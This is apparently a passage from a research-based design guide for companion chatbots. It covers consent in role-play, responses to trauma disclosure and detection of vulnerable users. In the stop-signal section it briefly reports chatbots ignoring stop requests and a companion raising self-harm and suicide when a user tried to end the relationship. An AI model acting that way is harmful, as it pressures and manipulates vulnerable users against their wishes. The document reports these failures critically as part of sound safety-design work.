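
Agreeing to a particular scene is more specific, but a story can drift from what the user agreed to in small steps. An argument becomes a shove, then a beating, then torture. If the chatbot compares each message only with the one before, no step looks large enough to ask about. The user may not notice either, until she is reading something she would have refused at the start.

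A stop signal gives users some protection when the other forms of consent have failed, but it can fail too. The chatbot may ignore it, as Replika often did, or the character may resist. When one woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* tried to end her relationship with a companion, it mentioned self-harm and suicide. A frightened user may also freeze and keep typing, so the fact that she hasn't used the stop signal doesn't prove that she is happy to continue.

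Users expect some control during the conversation. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about Character.AI, found 2,355 posts in which users wanted to manage boundaries around content or privacy. Some users had tried to correct a chatbot after it crossed a boundary. Huang and colleagues argue that leaving these boundaries to users is not enough, because the system's design shapes what happens.

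### Safety tools from tabletop role-play

Players of tabletop role-playing games faced a similar problem long before chatbots. They invent a story together as they play, so nobody can check it beforehand. Two widely used tools address this problem.

The game designer Ron Edwards developed Lines and Veils, a discussion that players have before a game. A line excludes something from the story, while a veil allows it to happen out of sight, as when a film fades to black. A player might draw a line at harm to children and a veil over torture.

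The X-Card handles what nobody foresaw. John Stavropoulos, who created it, explains how it works in Stavropoulos, in *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*|

At the start of a game, the organiser puts a card marked with an X on the table. Anyone can touch it when something makes them uncomfortable, and the group removes that content from the story without asking why. Players also have two milder options. They can say that something is making them nervous, or ask to replace one detail with another.

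Stavropoulos prefers the card to Lines and Veils partly because people often don't know what they don't want until they see it. He describes a player who ruled out non-consensual sex before a comedy game, then had her own character attempt it, because she had meant only that it should not happen to her character. He also warns that discussing limits can bring up the subjects people hope to avoid, so a chatbot's box for excluded themes should be optional.

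Nobody seems to have shown that these tools prevent harm. The *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* (2025) says the question "remains unanswered". It describes a player who found the tools themselves triggering, because removing events with no questions asked resembled how abusers silence people. Stavropoulos acknowledges this problem and adds that the card sometimes encourages more intense play because people know they can stop.

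Designers of digital spaces have built similar tools. *Facing the Illusion and Reality of Safety in Social VR* (2022) describes a one-touch button in the virtual reality platform Horizon Worlds that quickly removes a user from a situation. In *Skill Check*, Góngora et al. (2023) point to games that let players silently signal discomfort. They argue that this matters for AI systems that run role-playing games, but did not test the idea.

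A chatbot can rewrite a scene at once, and unlike in a tabletop role-playing group, no other player loses a plot they enjoy. But people at a table can see someone go pale, while a chatbot usually has only text. The chatbot also needs a reliable record of what the user excluded, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction from hundreds of messages ago.

### A consent procedure for role-play

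The following procedure combines these tools with the evidence on defaults. Its parts have different levels of support.

| Step | Default behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start low | The chatbot introduces no sexual or graphic content unless an adult asks for it | Direct but observational for sexual content; transferred for pre-selection |
| Offer specific settings | The app lists a few categories with examples and confirms any change | Transferred from imitation social media platforms |
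| Agree on the scene | Before an intense scene, the chatbot names the theme and asks what to leave out | Principle only |
| Provide a stop signal | A button and a simple word pause the story at any time | Principle only, although reviews show that failed stop signals upset users |
| Check at major changes | The chatbot asks again when the story is about to exceed the agreement | Principle only |
| Stop without pressure | The character falls silent, and the chatbot offers to change the scene, end it or talk | Principle only |
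| Remember limits | The chatbot keeps a limit for the rest of the conversation but asks again before the next intense scene | Principle only |

The stop button should work through the app's own software, so that it halts the reply even if the model misreads the situation. A typed "stop" is harder to interpret, because a character in a thriller may shout it as part of the plot. The chatbot should treat it as a real request until the user has said otherwise. If she wants her character to protest, she can choose a different word, such as "pause", that always ends the scene.

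To catch gradual escalation, the chatbot should compare the next message with the original agreement, not with the previous message. If the user agreed to a fist fight, a second punch doesn't require asking again, but a knife or a sexual threat does. The app can keep the agreement in a short note that the model receives with every message.

The chatbot should let a user's permission for intense content lapse sooner than a refusal. Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues point out in *Safety and Community Container Setting* that a player's limits can change within a single session, and that people may discover a limit only when someone has crossed it. If the chatbot relies on an outdated refusal, the user gets a milder story than she wanted, but if it relies on an outdated permission, she may get a scene that frightens her. The chatbot should ask before it stores a limit beyond the current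 conversation, as it should with other sensitive memories.

### A story that changes midway

Suppose an adult user asks for a thriller in which a gang boss kidnaps her character. Her settings allow violence but exclude sexual violence. Before starting, the chatbot asks how violent the story should get and whether to leave anything out. She wants threats, a fist fight and an escape, without detailed descriptions of injuries. The chatbot tells her that the pause button or the word "pause" will stop the story.

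For twenty minutes she writes long, playful messages. The kidnapper shouts and smashes a glass against the wall. Both fit the agreement, so the chatbot does not interrupt. Then he locks the bedroom door. Her replies shrink to a word or two, and she writes, "My ex used to do that."

The user has not used the stop signal, but she is now talking about her own life. The chatbot stops playing the kidnapper and writes, "I've paused the story. We can change what happens, leave it there, or talk about something else." It does not ask what her ex did or add a last line from the kidnapper.

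She wants to continue without the locked door. The chatbot confirms the change and returns to the moment before her character found the door locked. This time she finds it open. The chatbot keeps locked doors out of the rest of the story.

Ten minutes later, she asks for the fist fight. She agreed to it earlier, but that was before the story upset her, so the chatbot asks once whether she still wants the fight or would rather go straight to the escape. If she clearly wants the fight, it can write one without graphic injuries. If she seems distressed again, it should suggest ending the story for the night. If she begins to describe what her ex did, it should leave the role-play and respond to what she is telling it.

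When she returns the following week, the chatbot asks what kind of story she would like instead of automatically resuming the kidnapping story. If she agreed to let it remember the limit, it leaves out locked doors without mentioning why.

### Do checks spoil the story?

Users have good reasons to object to constant checks. A thriller loses its tension if the chatbot asks permission before every raised voice, and repeated questions can imply that an adult doesn't know what she wants. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI's filters annoyed users by cutting off replies halfway or at a dramatic moment. *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment* (2025), an evaluation of safety features in virtual reality, similarly noted that frequent messages could distract players and that safety suggestions could come across as passive-aggressive.

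Discomfort can also be part of the appeal. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* identified 1,254 posts about "violence play", in which users acted out combative or abusive scenes to feel powerful. In the special issue's editorial, one author writes that she would normally never have consented to harsh rejection or heartbreak in a role-play, but found it cathartic when it happened. A chatbot that asked for consent before every painful turn would have prevented that experience.

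These objections apply to frequent checks, but much less to a stop button, which interrupts nobody until someone presses it. Stavropoulos reports that the X-Card makes many game organisers feel freer to be creative because they no longer have to guess what players can tolerate. This is one designer's experience, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot, which is even less able to guess what a user can tolerate.

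Asking before a story becomes more intense is also less paternalistic than blocking every violent story, because the user decides instead of the company. If the chatbot asks before moving from a fist fight to torture, the user can agree to continue in a single sentence. The question is less intrusive if it is short and comes between scenes.

Users should be able to reduce the checks. A regular horror player might say at the start that anything short of sexual violence is fine, and the chatbot should then ask only before crossing that limit or when her state seems to have changed. She should not be able to turn off the stop signal, because keeping it has no downside for her. The chatbot also should not press her to go further for her own good. Bowman and colleagues advise against pushing players into triggering material as "exposure therapy", and a companion app at midnight is even less suitable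 for it than a game among friends.

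## Responding when a user discloses trauma

In the role-play above, a locked door led the user to mention her ex. Many disclosures are made this way, in half a sentence during a conversation about something else, and the chatbot has to reply before the user has indicated how much they want to say. The company can decide beforehand whether its chatbot should ever ask about trauma, how it should answer a disclosure, how much detail it should invite and when it should suggest talking to a person.

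### Whether to ask about trauma

*Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) pooled 70 samples with 73,959 participants in trauma research to examine research ethics committees' long-standing worry that questions about trauma harm the people who answer them. Participants generally found the experience positive and did not regret it. Taking part caused some immediate distress, but it was not extreme. People with a trauma history or PTSD felt more distress, particularly in studies that used interviews.

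Some people may react badly even when the average reaction is mild. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distressing effects from trauma research, with the middle half of the results ranging from 4.3% to 50%. The subject itself seems to cause some of this distress. In *Does trauma survey research cause more distress than other types*, researchers randomly assigned patients at a PTSD clinic to questionnaires about trauma or other subjects, and those who answered the trauma questions felt sadder and more tense.

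However, these participants had agreed to answer such questions. *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research* describes a survey of university students in Northern Ireland whose advertisements mentioned that it would ask about sexual trauma. Students with such trauma reported no more drawbacks than those without, and the researchers think the advance notice may have helped. *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents* describes a study in which researchers made sure participants knew they could skip a question, take a break or stop without a good reason. Only 3 of 186 judged taking part negatively. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study* (2015), a news article about the meta-analysis, DiLillo also stresses that participants are in a safe environment and can drop out at any time.

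By default, a chatbot should not ask about trauma unprompted. A user who asks for help with insomnia has not agreed to discuss trauma. If the chatbot asks whether she was abused as a child, she may feel obliged to answer, and nobody will check on her afterwards. Her answer should also make little difference, because under universal precaution the chatbot already treats her with care.

Sometimes a user only hints at trauma, for example by writing that she hasn't been the same "since the thing at the party". Ignoring the hint could seem like a refusal to hear about it. The chatbot can say, "You mentioned something at the party. You can tell me about it if you'd like, but you don't have to." If she doesn't take this up, it should drop the subject. Research on study participants suggests that asking in this way is unlikely to do lasting harm, though that evidence comes from a different setting.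 The advice not to screen everyone for trauma rests only on principle. Asking about suicide is a separate matter, because the answer changes what the chatbot should do next.

### Telling someone and telling nobody

*The effects of trauma non-disclosure* (Kempe, van der Velden and Wittmann, 2026) tested the common assumption that talking about a trauma heals and that keeping it secret harms. The participants were 1,258 Dutch adults who had been through violence, an accident or a serious threat in the past year. They belonged to a panel surveyed every year, so the researchers knew how anxious or depressed each person had been before the event.

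Ninety-eight people had told nobody. The researchers divided the others into four groups by how much they felt other people acknowledged what had happened to them. These participants rated statements such as "There is not enough sympathy for what happened to me".

| Group | People | High PTSD symptoms | Severe anxiety or depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone, high acknowledgment | 278 | 4.3% | 6.5% |
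| Told someone, fairly high acknowledgment | 334 | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Told someone, limited acknowledgment | 302 | 24.8% | 15.2% |
| Told nobody | 98 | 35.7% | 24.5% |
| Told someone, low acknowledgment | 246 | 55.3% | 31.3% |

Even before the event, nearly 30% of those who told nobody had severe anxiety or depression, compared with about 7% of those who later felt highly acknowledged. After adjusting for this and other differences, such as the type of event, the researchers found that people who had told someone and felt little acknowledgment had about twice the odds of high PTSD symptoms as people who had told nobody. The difference between these two groups in anxiety and depression was not statistically significant.

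The table probably exaggerates the effect of acknowledgment. The researchers measured acknowledgment and symptoms at the same time, and severe symptoms may make someone feel that nobody understands, however kind people are. The questions also covered the reactions of a person's whole circle, so we cannot expect one sympathetic reply from a chatbot to move a user from the fourth row to the first.

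Kempe and colleagues recommend encouraging disclosure only when the person has supportive relationships. *Understanding Trauma Disclosure* (2026), a fact sheet from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), is more positive and links early disclosure to fewer PTSD symptoms. But it warns that pressure to disclose can hinder recovery, and says disclosure works best when it is "survivor-led". A chatbot should therefore not promise that talking will help, or treat a user's silence as a problem to solve.

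### Reactions linked to worse symptoms

The University of Washington's *Avoid these phrases when trying to help an assault survivor* describes a 2019 meta-analysis, led by Emily Dworkin, of 51 studies of survivors of sexual assault and other violence between people. Survivors had worse mental health if others blamed them, dismissed them or withdrew from them. To the researchers' surprise, some well-meant reactions looked at least as harmful as blame. These included distracting survivors from their feelings, encouraging them not to talk or think about the assault, and trying to control their decisions.

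Unhelpful reactions to disclosure are common. Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2025), in *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, surveyed 173 women in Norway who had experienced a sexual assault within the past six months and had told someone. Most (85%) had been told at least sometimes that it wasn't their fault. But 48% said others had tried to take control of their decisions, and 35% had been told to stop thinking about it. About 40% had needed to calm someone who was furious with the perpetrator, and almost as many had needed to reassure someone who was upset.

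The researchers call these well-meant but unhelpful reactions "unsupportive acknowledgment". Women who experienced more of them had more post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers adjusted for how much support the women had in general.

Kind reactions to a disclosure of trauma show little link with recovery. Tirone, Orlowska and colleagues (2021), in *The association between social support and posttraumatic stress symptoms*, combined 29 studies of 6,510 adults, mostly women, who had survived sexual assault or abuse by partners or caregivers. Negative reactions to disclosure had a moderate correlation with worse PTSD symptoms (0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while the correlation for positive reactions was effectively zero (0.04). General support, such as having people to rely on, was associated with fewer symptoms (-0.28). Tirone and colleagues suggest that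 a single kind response may be too little to change what survivors have come to believe about themselves and other people.

Dworkin acknowledges that these findings do not prove that bad reactions cause symptoms. A survivor with worse symptoms may strain her friends' patience or remember their clumsy remarks more clearly. It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to chatbots. Blame from a chatbot may hurt less than blame from a sister, but a user who has told nobody else has no kinder response to compare it with.

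Still, designers can probably do more good by removing harmful replies than by polishing sympathetic ones. Three common chatbot habits resemble the reactions in these studies:

- Offering a breathing exercise as soon as someone mentions a rape can come across as a request to stop talking about it.
- "You need to report this" takes a decision away from her.
- "I'm heartbroken reading this" invites her to look after the listener, and also claims a feeling the chatbot may not have.

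In experiments for a University of Oregon dissertation, Foynes (2010) found that materials teaching people how to respond helped the least supportive listeners most. The equivalent for a chatbot is a short list, in the operator's instructions, of replies to avoid. Dworkin's advice to friends is a reasonable guide to what to do instead: show care, trust the survivor's view of events and her choices, and accept that her difficult feelings are valid. The evidence for this default is consistent, but it is correlational and comes from research on people rather than chatbots.

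### What chatbots have got wrong

The best-known failure was a failure to understand what users disclosed. The Mirro Center's *HSIR Project*, a page about research on trauma-informed chatbots, reports that in 2018 the mental-health apps Wysa and Woebot failed to recognise descriptions of child sexual abuse. Current language models understand free text much better, so this failure is now mainly of historical interest. But children may not have the words for abuse, and a model that recognises "my uncle rapes me" could still miss "I hate it when my uncle babysits". If a child discloses abuse, following her lead is not enough, because she needs an adult who can protect her.

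Newer systems can understand a message and still answer it badly. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) asked each of 18 university chaplains in the Nordic countries to build four chatbots with a tool for customising ChatGPT. One was for students in general and three were for fictional students, one of whom was grieving. Some chaplains were cautiously optimistic, but most focused on the chatbots' limitations. They complained that the replies were overwhelming and came too fast, and that the chatbots asked "overly curious questions" and could not convey that they were listening.

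The chaplains had written the instructions themselves, so good intentions evidently weren't enough to prevent these faults. But the study covers professionals' opinions of test conversations, not survivors' reactions, and chaplains may be inclined to think that care requires a human.

A pilot trial with Afghan women by Sofia Sahab and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), compared a "Supportive Listener" chatbot with standard GPT-4 and a waiting list. Comparing two chatbots helps separate the effect of how a chatbot responds from the effect of having one to talk to. However, the trial's outcome, overall well-being, is broad. Randomized trials could eventually show whether a particular reply to a disclosure helps, but researchers would have to vary that reply.

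### Agreeing too much

Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that training a model to be warm may also make it too agreeable. This is a particular problem after a user discloses trauma, when contradicting her seems cruel. A model that over-validates endorses everything she says because she is in pain, including conclusions that may be false or harmful to her.

Suppose a user writes, "He raped me, and I should have known better than to go there." A chatbot that mirrors her view might answer that it is understandable to regret going. This sounds gentle but supports the idea that she was at fault. A better reply acknowledges her self-blame without agreeing with it, such as "A lot of people blame themselves afterwards. Going there didn't make it your fault."

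Other conclusions support the user's anger rather than her guilt. She may write that her mother must have known all along, or that she will never be able to trust anyone again. The chatbot can say how lonely it must be to think that her mother knew, but it should not agree that her mother did. It has no way of telling, and if it agrees, the user may cut off someone who could help her. It also should not agree that the damage is permanent.

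A chatbot shouldn't cross-examine a user who discloses trauma or ask for proof, because this can look like disbelief, which has done survivors a great deal of harm. *The truth project paper one* (Barker, Ford and colleagues, 2023) describes how courts and psychologists have long treated people who report childhood sexual abuse as unreliable witnesses. The chatbot can take the user's account of what happened as true for the purposes of the conversation while remaining neutral about other people's motives and the future.

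The chatbot also must not add to a user's account of what happened. If a user has nightmares and can't remember much of her childhood, the chatbot should not suggest that somebody abused her. Barker and colleagues explain that psychologists have led research participants to believe in events that never happened, and that defence lawyers have used the idea of false memories to discredit real survivors. A chatbot's leading questions could plant a false belief in one user, and a log of them could weaken another user's case in court.

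The advice on over-validation is based only on principle and needs testing, because a model told to agree less might become argumentative. The safest instruction is a narrow one that tells the model to accept the user's feelings, reject self-blame, and avoid confirming guesses.

### Avoidance, exposure and debriefing

The hardest decision is how much detail to invite. Avoiding reminders is a symptom of PTSD that also helps to keep the disorder going. A man who was mugged in a car park feels relieved whenever he parks elsewhere, so he keeps doing it and never learns that he could use a car park safely. He may avoid the memory in the same way, and if he pushes it away each time, he doesn't find out that he can bear to remember and that the fear passes. This is why Dworkin thinks distraction can backfire. Staying with difficult feelings is already hard, and friends make it harder when they urge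 a survivor to tune out.

Trauma-focused therapies have patients approach the memory rather than avoid it, and they can work well. Lambert and Alhassoon pooled 12 studies of these therapies in adult refugees and found a large reduction in PTSD symptoms (0.91 on a measure very similar to *d*). Changing the subject whenever a user mentions an assault is therefore not a safe default for a chatbot, because it may help the user avoid the memory.

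In therapies that revisit traumatic memories, a therapist assesses the patient, explains the method, agrees on a pace and returns to the memory over several sessions. If the patient becomes overwhelmed, the therapist notices and changes course. A chatbot that keeps asking "What happened next?" makes the user recall the trauma without any of this support. The user may close the app at the worst point in the story, alone and more convinced that remembering is unbearable.

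Psychological debriefing is closer to what this chatbot does. A counsellor meets people soon after a traumatic event, encourages them to go over it and tells them their reactions are normal. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 randomized trials of a single session held within a month of the event and found that debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress.

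One trial found that people who received debriefing were more likely to have PTSD a year later (odds ratio 2.51, confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). At this odds ratio, if 10% of people would otherwise have had PTSD, debriefing would raise that to about 22%. The confidence interval was wide and most of the 15 trials reviewed were of poor quality, so the evidence that debriefing fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it harms. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

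*Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that repeatedly going over the event may do harm by interrupting the recovery that most people make without treatment. Harm may also take time to appear. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* reports that the studies with the longest follow-up were more likely to find negative effects. A company that asks users how they feel at the end of a chat could therefore miss such harm.

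Adding sessions doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits from longer programmes, but the evidence was too uncertain to recommend them for everyone exposed to trauma. This research doesn't support having a companion chatbot ask a user about an assault every evening for two weeks, either.

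Debriefing still has defenders. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, found no consistent benefit overall, although four of its controlled studies showed significant benefits and one showed significant harm. According to ISTSS, people who disclose trauma in more detail tend to have better symptom outcomes, but they also risk more negative reactions. The detail may not be the cause of the better outcomes, because people who can describe an event fully may have been recovering better to begin with.

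For a chatbot, the most important difference is whether the user chooses to recount the event. The debriefing trials tested a procedure that encouraged people to do so whether or not they would have chosen to, so they don't show that listening to someone who wants to talk is harmful. If a user begins to tell the whole story, the chatbot should let her, because stopping her would resemble the "stop thinking about it" reaction. It should keep its replies short, avoid repeating graphic details, and occasionally remind her that she can pause.

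By default, the chatbot should not change the subject or ask for details of the event. It can ask for a fact it needs in order to help, and should say why it is asking. For example, if a user wants to know whether to see a doctor after a rape, the chatbot can explain that some treatments are urgent and ask roughly when the rape happened. If a user asks the chatbot to guide her through exposure therapy, the chatbot should explain how the treatment works and offer to help her find a therapist.

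The evidence against drawing out details of a user's trauma and the evidence against deflecting the disclosure both come from settings other than chatbots. There is fairly strong evidence that drawing out details does not help, and weaker evidence that it does harm. The evidence against deflecting is mostly correlational.

### Survivors who told their stories once

The Truth Project shows that describing trauma once can go well. As part of a public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, more than 6,000 adult survivors described their experiences to the project between 2016 and 2021, in person, by phone or video, or in writing. Barker and colleagues evaluated its trauma-informed approach using 66 survey responses and seven follow-up interviews. Participants mostly found the approach helpful, though a small number reported harmful effects after their session. The researchers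 conclude that the results challenge the belief that these survivors cannot safely talk about what happened.

The participants had far more support than a chatbot can give. A support worker could phone them beforehand to plan the session, offer emotional support on the day and follow up for two or three weeks. Across the whole project, 78% used this service. Survivors had also helped to design the process and tested all of it, including the booking system.

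The evaluation is limited because its 66 respondents came from a forum the inquiry had set up, the two researchers who designed the survey worked for the inquiry, and people who had a bad experience may have been less willing to answer.

Barker and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of survivors' experiences of a similar inquiry in Northern Ireland. More than half the participants called taking part positive, but 47% described it as traumatizing and 29% reported longer-term emotional consequences. The harm can also come later, so a user who thanks a chatbot for listening may still be very distressed that night.

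A chatbot can copy some features of the Truth Project, such as letting people choose how to tell their story and telling them in advance what will happen to what they share. Before a user closes the app, it can also help her plan the next hour by asking a simple question that doesn't reopen the story, such as "What would you like to do after this?" Applying these features to chatbots relies on analogy, because the project's results can't show how well they would work without its support staff.

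### Two replies to one disclosure

Suppose an adult user has been complaining about her manager and then writes, "He shouts just like my stepfather, who used to hit me. I've never told anyone that." Both replies below are meant to be kind.

| Part of the reply | Probing reply | Reply that follows her lead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "That's horrific. You were abused, and it has clearly affected your whole life." | "I'm sorry he hit you. That should never have happened." |
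| Middle | "How old were you when it started, and what did he hit you with?" | "It makes sense that the shouting at work is hard to be around." |
| Invitation | "Getting it all out will help you heal." | "You can tell me more about him, or we can stay with your manager. Either is fine." |
| Advice | "You need to tell your family and find a trauma therapist." | None yet |

In the probing opening, the chatbot makes strong claims about her life, which it knows almost nothing about. She may well call it abuse, but she hasn't yet, and she didn't say that it had affected everything. The other opening uses her own word, "hit", and still makes clear that he was in the wrong.

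In the middle line, the probing reply asks for two details that would not help the chatbot support her. It also turns her attention from her manager's office back to her stepfather's house. The alternative focuses on the connection she made between her manager and her stepfather, which is probably why she mentioned him.

The promise that "getting it all out will help you heal" contradicts the debriefing trials and makes silence seem like a failure. The alternative reply leaves the user free to talk about either her manager or her stepfather. If it mentioned only her manager, she might think the chatbot didn't want to hear about her stepfather.

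The last line of the probing reply tells her what to do and may be dangerous. Her family may have known about the violence, and some of them may still side with her stepfather. The second reply gives no advice because she hasn't asked for any and doesn't seem to be in danger.

Following her lead has a real drawback. If she goes back to talking about her manager, the chatbot won't mention her stepfather again, and she may stay silent for another twenty years. But she has now told someone and got a calm answer, and the chatbot has said that she can tell it more. If she later says that she can't sleep or that she freezes when people shout, the chatbot can mention that such reactions are common after violence and that good treatments exist.

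### When to suggest a person

The chatbot should respond to the disclosure before suggesting that the user talk to a person, unless someone is in immediate danger. If a user says "I've never told anyone that" and the chatbot first replies with a list of therapists, she may conclude that she has said something unacceptable.

The chatbot has good reasons to eventually suggest that she turn to a person. In the studies that Tirone and colleagues pooled, it was general support that was associated with fewer symptoms, and a chatbot can't drive her to an appointment or sit beside her in court. If her symptoms have lasted more than a month and disrupt her life, the chatbot should tell her plainly, without diagnosing her, that she may have PTSD and that there are effective treatments for it. It should also suggest a person when she asks for help it can't give, or when conversations with it repeatedly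 leave her feeling worse.

The chatbot should be careful about whom it suggests the user confide in, because in the Dutch study people who told others and felt little acknowledgment had more PTSD symptoms than those who told nobody. A user who is told to "talk to someone you trust" may not have such a person or know who it is. The chatbot could ask instead, "Has anyone been good to talk to when things were hard before?" It should never suggest a partner or relative by default, since that person may be the one who hurt the user. Abusive partners often isolate the person they abuse from everyone else, so the user may have nobody to name. In that case a survivors' organisation or a therapist is a better suggestion than a friend.

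If she does want to tell a friend, the chatbot can help her decide how much to say. She might write, "Something happened when I was young that I'd like to tell you about. I don't need advice, just for you to listen." That lowers the risk of a clumsy reaction and lets her stop there if the friend responds badly. If she doesn't want to tell a friend, the chatbot should accept that and not repeat the suggestion in every reply, because pushing would be another way of taking control.

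Evidence from other settings backs both the value of lasting support and the warning against pressure. The timing and wording of the suggestion are based only on principle.

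## Reading signs of vulnerability

Some users tell a chatbot about their trauma outright, but many people at risk only give hints, either in what they say or in how and when they use the product. A vulnerability signal is anything in a user's words or pattern of use that suggests a raised risk of harm. Some chatbot companies already look for these signals and change their products' behaviour when they find them, so designers need to know how often the signals are misleading and how a wrong guess could harm the user.

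### What the signals indicate

Most signals also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation | How much it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "I don't want to be here any more" | She is at a dull party | A lot, once the meaning is clear |
| Tone | Replies shrink to a word or two | He is typing on a crowded bus | Little on its own |
| Time and length of use | Four hours of chat after midnight | She works nights | Little on its own |
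| Change over weeks | He stops mentioning his friends | He has been busy at work | Possibly more, because it compares him with himself |
| Stated or predicted age | The account seems to belong to a 15-year-old | A father is helping with homework | Whether to apply protections for minors, not whether the user is distressed |

A chatbot may be the only one a user tells explicitly about their distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts before her death. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of these users said they had told nobody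 about doing so.

Tone is harder to interpret, partly because the chatbot influences it. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affected how users rated their own mood, so a user's gloomy message may partly reflect the gloomy reply before it. They also warn that models may poorly process the disorganised language that sometimes accompanies psychosis or mania, because their training data included little of it.

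The four-week trial described earlier, which linked heavy use to loneliness, was part of the joint OpenAI and MIT research presented in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Dohnány and colleagues note that a small group of the most isolated participants accounted for the bad outcomes in this research. A chatbot can therefore infer little about most heavy users from long sessions.

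### From a score to a change in behaviour

A classifier's score changes the chatbot's behaviour only when it crosses a threshold the company has set. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. A high score can also switch on stricter content settings or bring in a human reviewer.

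Lowering a classifier's threshold helps it find more people in danger but also raises more false alarms. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

The result also depends on how much text the classifier reads. A request for help writing a will looks ordinary by itself, but less so after an hour of messages about being a burden to everyone. If those messages came in an earlier chat, a classifier that reads only the current one will miss the connection.

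*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's answer to this, the "safety summary". A model writes a short factual note about earlier signs of danger, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes evidently contain mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to treat a user with suspicion for reasons she can't guess.

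### How accurate is detection?

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. OpenAI's announcements give neither figure for its detectors. They mostly report how well its models reply, which does not show how well the detectors work, because a model can answer a desperate message well even if no classifier flagged it.

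OpenAI's automated evaluation rated 91% of the replies from its updated GPT-5 model as meeting the company's guidelines on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

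In OpenAI's internal tests, the safety summaries and related training raised the rate of safe replies by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so readers can't tell from this figure what share of replies was still unsafe.

The clinicians who assessed replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They would probably also disagree about whether some users were at risk, and a classifier trained on such judgements can't give more certain answers than the clinicians could.

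Simulated users avoid part of this problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used language models to play ten characters, each with a suicide risk set in advance at none, low, high or immediate. Some characters spoke openly and others only hinted. Because researchers know each character's risk, they can count both missed dangers and false alarms. However, each of the 90 conversations ended after 20 turns or 4,000 words, too soon to reveal changes that take weeks.

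Tests of finished products have been less encouraging. In October 2026, ChatGPT's alerts to parents failed in a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, according to Chakarian's Los Angeles Times report, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relayed Reuters, the testers created more than ten accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. None of the accounts produced a timely alert, and only those with weeks of such conversations produced any.

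OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough. The test was small, and it can't show whether the classifier missed the danger or a later step failed. Common Sense Media points out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often its systems fail to send an alert when they should.

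OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company's system predicts a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have stated. The technology news site The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

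The system also misclassifies adults as teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode and resented having to prove their age. They can do so with a selfie, but adults who never verify may not stay correctly classified, since OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says an updated prediction can later move an adult account into the teen version.

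### How many users show signs of risk

OpenAI's most recent published estimates of the shares of users and messages appear to be from October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
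| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figures in the suicide row measure slightly different things, because the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The three groups overlap, so their shares can't be added together.

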